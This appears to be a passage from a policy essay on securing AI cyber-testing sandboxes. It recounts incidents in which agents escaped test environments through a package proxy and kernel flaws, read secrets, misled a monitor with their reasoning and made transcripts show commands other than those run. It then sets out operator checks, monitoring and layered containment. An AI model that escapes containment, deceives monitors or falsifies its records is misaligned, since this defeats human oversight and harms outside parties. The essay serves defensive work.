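Transcripts may also be misleading. Mythos 5's written reasoning led one of Anthropic's monitors to treat a real attack as a simulation, and some of OpenAI's agents made the record show a different command from the one that ran. Comparing transcripts with network logs kept outside the sandbox would help with both problems, because those logs show where a connection went regardless of what the model wrote.

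People looking for faults can also overlook a whole system because nobody thinks of it as a risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were off on platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But its February risk report had not covered these platforms, and the company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at the time from "very low" to "low". It also now considers other similar problems "unknown to us" more likely. It learned of a second failure on the same platforms only through an outside tip.

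An outside investigator may notice what a company has overlooked, if the terms of the investigation allow it. METR's agreement with Anthropic, signed by early September, covers the four break-ins and also gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period in which they happened. Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. These terms are broader than those Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI. The investigation was initially planned to last eight weeks, with an option to extend it. METR still has to rely largely on the records Anthropic kept.

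## How managed operation prevents and catches these faults

A search of old transcripts can find a fault only after a model has run into it. Operators can find most of the same faults sooner by checking the environment before a test, watching it during the test and cleaning up afterwards. Managed operation means that named people do this for every test, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Most of these steps are routine in a well-run computer department, but agents find a skipped step much faster than an ordinary office worker would. In October, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for testers. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) tells operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

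### Before the test

Every test needs a named owner with the authority to delay it. If a laboratory and an evaluation partner share the test, they also need one written description of the setup that covers internet access. Anthropic and Irregular both thought their machines were offline, and a written description would at least have given somebody a statement to check. Irregular now plans to document each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers. The owner should also decide when to reconsider an accepted risk, which AISI did too late.

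The owner then lists every service the sandbox can reach, everything those services can reach, and who maintains each one. At OpenAI, such a list would have shown that the sandbox could reach the package proxy and, through it, the internet. The owner should switch off anything that nobody maintains. Anthropic retired old configurations and shared internal services during the security effort it began in April, but it admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The list therefore has to include partners' systems.

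The network should block all connections by default, with a written reason for each exception. Anthropic's rules for partners allow one exception by default, the connection to the model's interface. The block must also cover shared services, and it must operate from outside the sandbox, or an agent that gains administrator access inside could remove it. OpenAI is adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries, as its agents did when they set up public load balancers.

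Anthropic also tells partners to keep the model's API keys outside the sandbox. An agent with a key could start more copies of the model, and the test software would not record what they did. If a test needs another service that requires a login, a gateway outside the sandbox can add the credentials to approved requests so that the agent never holds them.

Any rights the agent needs should cover a single run and expire when it ends. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. OpenAI's shared login is a good reason to give each run its own login.

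Patching needs a deadline because somebody nearly always has a run in progress that they don't want to interrupt. Starks (2026) reports in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* that the FBI is urging organisations to replace quarterly updates with continuous patching based on risk. For a test host, the deadline can be roughly the time current runs take to finish. If the machine accepts no new work, most tests of the kind described above would end within two or three days, and it could then restart. A three-day limit would have closed the kernel flaw at OpenAI on about 7 July, 12 days before agents used it. The test software can enforce the limit by blocking new runs on any machine that has missed it.

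The owner should also run a known solution through the finished environment, because a model that can't complete its task tends to look for an unintended route. Anthropic requires partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are solvable by the intended route. Tasks that nobody has solved, like many in ExploitGym, can't pass such a check, so they need a label marking them as unsolved and an approved way for the model to give up.

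Running a known solution proves only that the intended route works. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had reassessed how it designs evaluations. In November, a misconfigured router still let GPT-6.2 Astra skip the first stage of the Zero Energy range. The intended solution would presumably have worked despite this fault. To find such faults, somebody has to try steps that should fail, such as reaching an internal server directly from outside.

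The prompt needs checking as well. Anthropic now wants partners to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, whereas a false claim gives the model a reason to believe that real systems are simulated. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software of its public coding product cut models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1% of the previous rate. This measure takes little effort, but the Australian guidance advises against relying on prompts alone, and Anthropic's replays showed that a reminder can lose much of its effect within a few turns.

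Finally, someone has to test the sandbox's boundary from inside, and Anthropic asks partners to give this job to the model under test. The model examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the machines have no internet access, and ideally the test runs inside a second sandbox.

One attempt is not enough. Suppose that a model finds a certain weakness in one attempt out of 1,000. A single trial would miss it 99.9% of the time, but over 3,000 independent runs the chance that at least one agent finds it is

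1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Anthropic therefore recommends testing at length before a large evaluation. An ordinary connection test is still the better way to find an open network.

### A worked pre-run check

Suppose a laboratory plans 500 runs of a hacking test. The agent will work in a container inside a virtual machine, attack a simulated company and install packages through a proxy. On the morning of the test, the owner goes through ten checks, most of them from inside the sandbox using the agent's account. The laboratory and the results are invented.

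| Check | Expected result | Actual result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect directly to an outside address | Refused | Refused | Pass |
| Ask the proxy for a web page that is not on its approved list | Refused | The page arrives | Fail |
| Contact the host's management interface | No answer | No answer | Pass |
| Search files and settings for credentials | Only this run's package login | Also a colleague's cloud key | Fail |
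| Store a file on the proxy | Refused | Refused | Pass |
| Compare the host's kernel with the latest security release | No fix more than three days late | One fix nine days late | Fail |
| Look up the simulated company's name on the public internet | No match | No match | Pass |
| Run the known solution | Retrieves the flag | Retrieves the flag | Pass |
| Try to skip the first stage of the exercise | Fails | Fails | Pass |
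| Make a harmless forbidden connection to trigger the monitor | An alert, and the run ends | An alert, but the run continues | Fail |

The owner postpones the test. She puts a firewall around the proxy, because an agent could have reached the internet through it. A team that had tried only a direct connection would have missed this route and gone ahead with the test. The owner also installs the kernel fix, connects the monitor to the control that ends a run, and takes the cloud key out of the sandbox. She has the key replaced because nobody can tell who has already read it.

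She then repeats all ten checks, including the six that had already passed. The known solution now fails because the new firewall blocks a package it needs. She approves the one registry that supplies the package and runs the checks again, and all ten pass.

A refused connection doesn't prove that the sandbox is closed, because the checking program may be broken. The owner therefore tries the same connection from a machine that is supposed to have internet access. If that also fails, she can't tell whether the sandbox is closed, so she treats the check as failed.

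Ten passed connection tests on Monday are weak evidence that a sandbox would still pass on Friday. OpenAI points out that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. The connection tests are quick enough to repeat throughout a run, and OpenAI is adding automated programs that regularly test whether its controls still work.

### During the test

A live monitor must be given the scope of the exercise to distinguish an attack on the simulated company from an attack on a real one. Anthropic requires partners to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and to end any run that leaves the scope. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

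Staff also need the authority to act on an alert. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pages them at any hour for the most serious alerts. If they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 19 July, even if notification and review had each taken the full 30 minutes, staff would have paused the tests by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets. Because only a false alarm now justifies continuing, the rule would also have applied on 27 June, when staff understood the alert and let the run continue.

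OpenAI is working on software that ends a test if the people it pages don't respond, and on tools that stop every run of a given type across the company. The Australian guidance recommends that operators test their emergency shutdown procedures. A drill might have found the version of OpenAI's research model that was still running six days after the company reported shutting down that family of models.

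The US agencies also want senior executives, once they know the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart work (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). This makes more sense for restarting than for pausing. An engineer who has to find an executive on a Sunday morning before pausing work will lose time, and an unnecessary pause does little harm. Restarting should need a more senior decision because it can put outsiders at risk if done unnecessarily.

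### After the test

After an ordinary run, the operator should destroy the environment and build a new one. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. Replacing the environment removes notes, altered settings and stolen keys without anyone having to find them, provided the operator also clears shared storage.

After a suspected break-in, staff should first cut off the agents' access and copy the logs and disks, because rebuilding destroys evidence. They should then replace every credential the agents could have read, even those with no sign of misuse, because a search of the logs can miss most of the stolen ones, as Hugging Face's first search did. Staff can then rebuild the machines and shared services from clean copies and test the boundary again. The US agencies list verifying and strengthening containment before a restart as a separate practice. Skipping it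 can leave a way out of the sandbox, as happened when OpenAI restarted on 7 July before closing the proxy's route to the internet.

The review should include attempts that failed. The US agencies define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent's attempt to make OpenAI's proxy fetch files on 8 May was probably a near-miss by this definition. It happened seven weeks before agents took over the server.

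Operators then need to tell the people affected, who, like the Philadelphia police, may be unable to discover the cause themselves. They also need to tell others who might have the same fault. On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google confirmed its case six weeks later, and in the meantime outside testers could not judge how widespread the problem was.

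The US agencies ask operators to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. They also recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which an open-source maintainer could use after noticing a strange contributor.

### How the three organisations' reforms compare

| | Anthropic's rules for partners | OpenAI's plan | AISI's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
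| Internet access | None by default, with exceptions considered case by case | None for high-risk work, direct or indirect, except through a cached service | Staff must justify it, and cyber ranges get finer network controls |
| Isolation | A hardened sandbox | Virtual machines and two independent layers of network control | Settings tailored to each test |
| Checks before a run | Verify the settings, have the model try to escape, confirm that the task is solvable | Regular automated attacks on the environment by OpenAI's own models | Confirm that the task is correctly specified and solvable |
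| Live monitoring | Ends a run that leaves the scope and alerts a person | Pages staff, who pause the work unless they can rule out a real problem | Flags or blocks actions outside the scope |
| Progress | In force since August | Partly in place, partly in development | First phase complete by 1 October |

Anthropic's rules are the most useful for another tester because they are specific enough to follow. But a partner's promise to follow them is not enough after the incidents at Irregular. Anthropic says it has asked partners to commit to the rules, but it doesn't mention inspecting their systems.

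OpenAI's plan most directly addresses what went wrong in its own case. It bans indirect internet access for high-risk work and requires the company to isolate, restrict or replace any supporting service that offers a way around the boundary. Much of the plan, including the company-wide shutdown tools, was unfinished when OpenAI published it. The plan also doesn't specifically commit OpenAI to removing or labeling the unsolved tasks that drew so many agents to the message board. Neither OpenAI's plan nor Anthropic's rules set a deadline for patches.

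AISI goes furthest in questioning the original decision to allow internet access. It also wants testers to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and to limit in advance how far it could get. Zero Energy suggests that the network controls took effect sooner than the checks on the ranges themselves, since the November test had no internet access but still had a faulty router.

### Irregular's white paper and the lack of a shared standard

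Irregular had apparently not published its promised white paper by early December. Work on shared rules had begun before the summer's incidents. RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* a taskforce it set up with experts from laboratories, testing organisations and the security industry.

The US document is now the closest thing to a common standard. Its ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They leave testers some discretion. For example, the agencies recommend a strict list of approved network destinations "where possible", which a tester under time pressure could interpret loosely.

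Britain is taking a similar approach. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), AISI offers to help developers establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but says it is not trying to impose requirements. US senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds went further, urging the Trump administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing, according to Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

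An inspection would probably help more than another document. Irregular believes better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind, which means the advice was already available. The US agencies recommend independent auditors, who could run a connection test on a partner's machines without taking either company's word for the result. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms. An established firm seems well suited to checking a firewall, but working out why a model misbehaved takes different expertise.

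### Evidence from ordinary computer security

No laboratory seems to have published a comparison of incident rates before and after its reforms, so the best evidence that basic controls work comes from ordinary computer networks, where intruders exploit many of the same faults.

In 2023, CISA's red team, specialists who attack an organisation with its permission, spent about five months breaking into a large US government agency. The team got in through a web server that the agency had left unpatched for three months. The agency took more than two weeks to fix the flaw after the team reported it, and an unknown third party also exploited it.

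The team then found an old backup containing a protected password for a neglected administrator account. The password was weak and worked for the same account on many servers, so the team could move through much of that part of the network. The team did not get administrator rights on servers where the account had a different password.

The team also lacked the credentials to move from this part of the network into the agency's Windows systems, so it had to get into those separately by tricking an employee with an email. It then found a former employee's file of passwords, some unchanged for more than eight years. A central identity management system blocked several common ways to reuse stolen credentials, but the team got around it, partly by using accounts the agency had never added to that system.

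Changed passwords and separated systems held the attackers back, but they got through where the same organisation still used old passwords. This is useful evidence because a comparison between two organisations might reflect differences in their staff, budgets or attackers.

However, none of the controls stopped the team permanently. It eventually took full control of both parts of the network, and the agency did not detect it during this phase, even when a bug in one of the team's tools sent out eight gigabytes of data in an afternoon. This is a single case, which CISA published to illustrate the need for several layers of defence. It is better evidence that basic controls slow intruders down than that they keep them out.

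Larger data sets have their own selection problems. AISI recommends that companies require Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic security controls, throughout their supply chains. If certified companies suffer fewer breaches, that may be partly because careful companies are more likely to apply. Verizon's annual breach reports, which collect cases from many investigators, can show how intruders got in. But they don't count all the organisations that had the same weakness and suffered no breach, so they can't show how much a control reduces the risk.

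Any effect may also be larger or smaller in a test sandbox. An agent under test starts inside, has instructions to attack something and may get thousands of attempts, while an ordinary intruder starts outside and may give up or choose an easier target. A fault that an office could leave unfixed for years without harm is therefore more dangerous in a sandbox. This strengthens the case for fixing it, but a control that only slows an intruder also gives less protection there.

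### Whether tests should have internet access

Some testers think isolation makes a test too unrealistic. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argued this more than a year before the summer's disclosures. If a sealed test misses a dangerous ability, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards.

Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports that the incidents intensified the debate over connecting cyber tests to the internet. Technology firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation, so connecting them deliberately would be a major shift. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said testers have to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, argued that models are already being tested on the internet,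 intentionally or not, and that the damage is done. His argument explains why companies should prepare for such models, but past damage is a poor reason to allow more.

Lahav's argument is better, but how much realism a test loses depends on what the model would use the internet for. Testers can supply tools and documentation through a cached copy of the web or a gateway that only allows downloads. They can also build simulated websites, as Anthropic did to recreate its incidents. Leaked credentials scattered across the real web and strangers whom a model might deceive are much harder to imitate, so a sealed test will probably underestimate a model's ability to exploit them. But the strangers haven't agreed to take part, and testers can study deception with volunteers or simulated people.

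Internet access also lets a model look up the answer, and isolated tests can still inform important decisions, as Zero Energy did.

For most tests, isolation seems worth its drawbacks. Anthropic's sensible condition for the exceptions is to consider first whether testers can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. AISI's July evaluation would have failed that condition because nobody was watching the runs live.

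### Short deadlines and false alarms

Irregular's short deadlines leave little time for checks, but most of the checks in the invented example can be automated and would then take minutes. Running the known solution may take hours, but the team can do that when it builds the exercise and repeat it after changes. Skipping the checks can cause far longer delays. AISI's highest-risk tests stopped for about two months after its July incident.

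Laboratories also have some control over these deadlines because they decide when to release a model. A testing company may find it hard to demand another day if a competitor will do without it. This is a good reason for laboratories to require the checks in every contract, so that a careful tester doesn't lose business.

Irregular's complaint about false alarms in hacking tests is harder to address, although a monitor that only checks where connections go avoids most of them. Based on its red-team exercise, CISA similarly recommends defining normal activity and flagging everything else, because lists of known bad activity mostly produce unmanageable noise.

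Judging the model's behaviour takes more work. When NIST built a system to find cheating in transcripts, it started with "overzealous" AI reviewers that flagged too much. Staff then read the flagged cases and refined the criteria to reduce false alarms. This approach suits a review after the test better than live monitoring, where a false alarm may end a run. Even in live monitoring, testers can often tolerate false alarms. If a monitor wrongly stops 1% of 1,000 runs, they have to repeat ten.

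Testers can't hand all of this work to AI. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in tests, because there is so much data. The US guidance cautions against relying on AI monitors alone. They can be misled, as the Anthropic monitor was by Mythos 5's reasoning.

OpenAI is more optimistic about monitoring what models write as they reason, and says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and an alert helps only if staff act on it. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems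 after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not improved as quickly. Poor detection also makes a lockdown less reliable, because it can fail unnoticed if nobody monitors it, as Irregular's did.

### Flaws that nobody knows about

Even careful operators can't patch a vulnerability before a fix exists, and models found zero-days both at OpenAI and in the Trail of Bits trial. A laboratory could pass every check in the invented example and still have a sandbox breached through a zero-day.

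The best protection is to make sure that a single flaw can't defeat containment. OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each security goal and says that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". Its new design has separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster, so an agent that escapes from its virtual machine should still face a closed network.

The barriers have to be independent for this to work. Suppose that each of three barriers has a 5% chance of being open at a given moment. If their faults are independent, the chance that all three are open is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that a single mistake opens all three, perhaps because one administrator account controls them. The chance of an open path becomes

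0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05³ ≈ 1%

or about 1 in 99. The shared account has made an open path about 80 times as likely. A fourth barrier under the same account would barely help, while giving each barrier its own account would help a great deal. The same reasoning applies to barriers that run on one kernel, use one company's software or depend on one hurried engineer.

Real barriers are never fully independent, and an agent that can find one zero-day may find another. But it has to find the second from a more restricted position, and a monitor can detect its failed attempts. OpenAI's outbound controls stopped one such agent on 9 July, until it went through the package proxy.

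Anthropic is trying to find such flaws first by having unreleased models attack its virtual-machine software. OpenAI plans to run the same kind of attack continuously on its research systems. An AI that carries out these attacks also needs a sandbox, so the US agencies advise using AI for this only where an action outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems.
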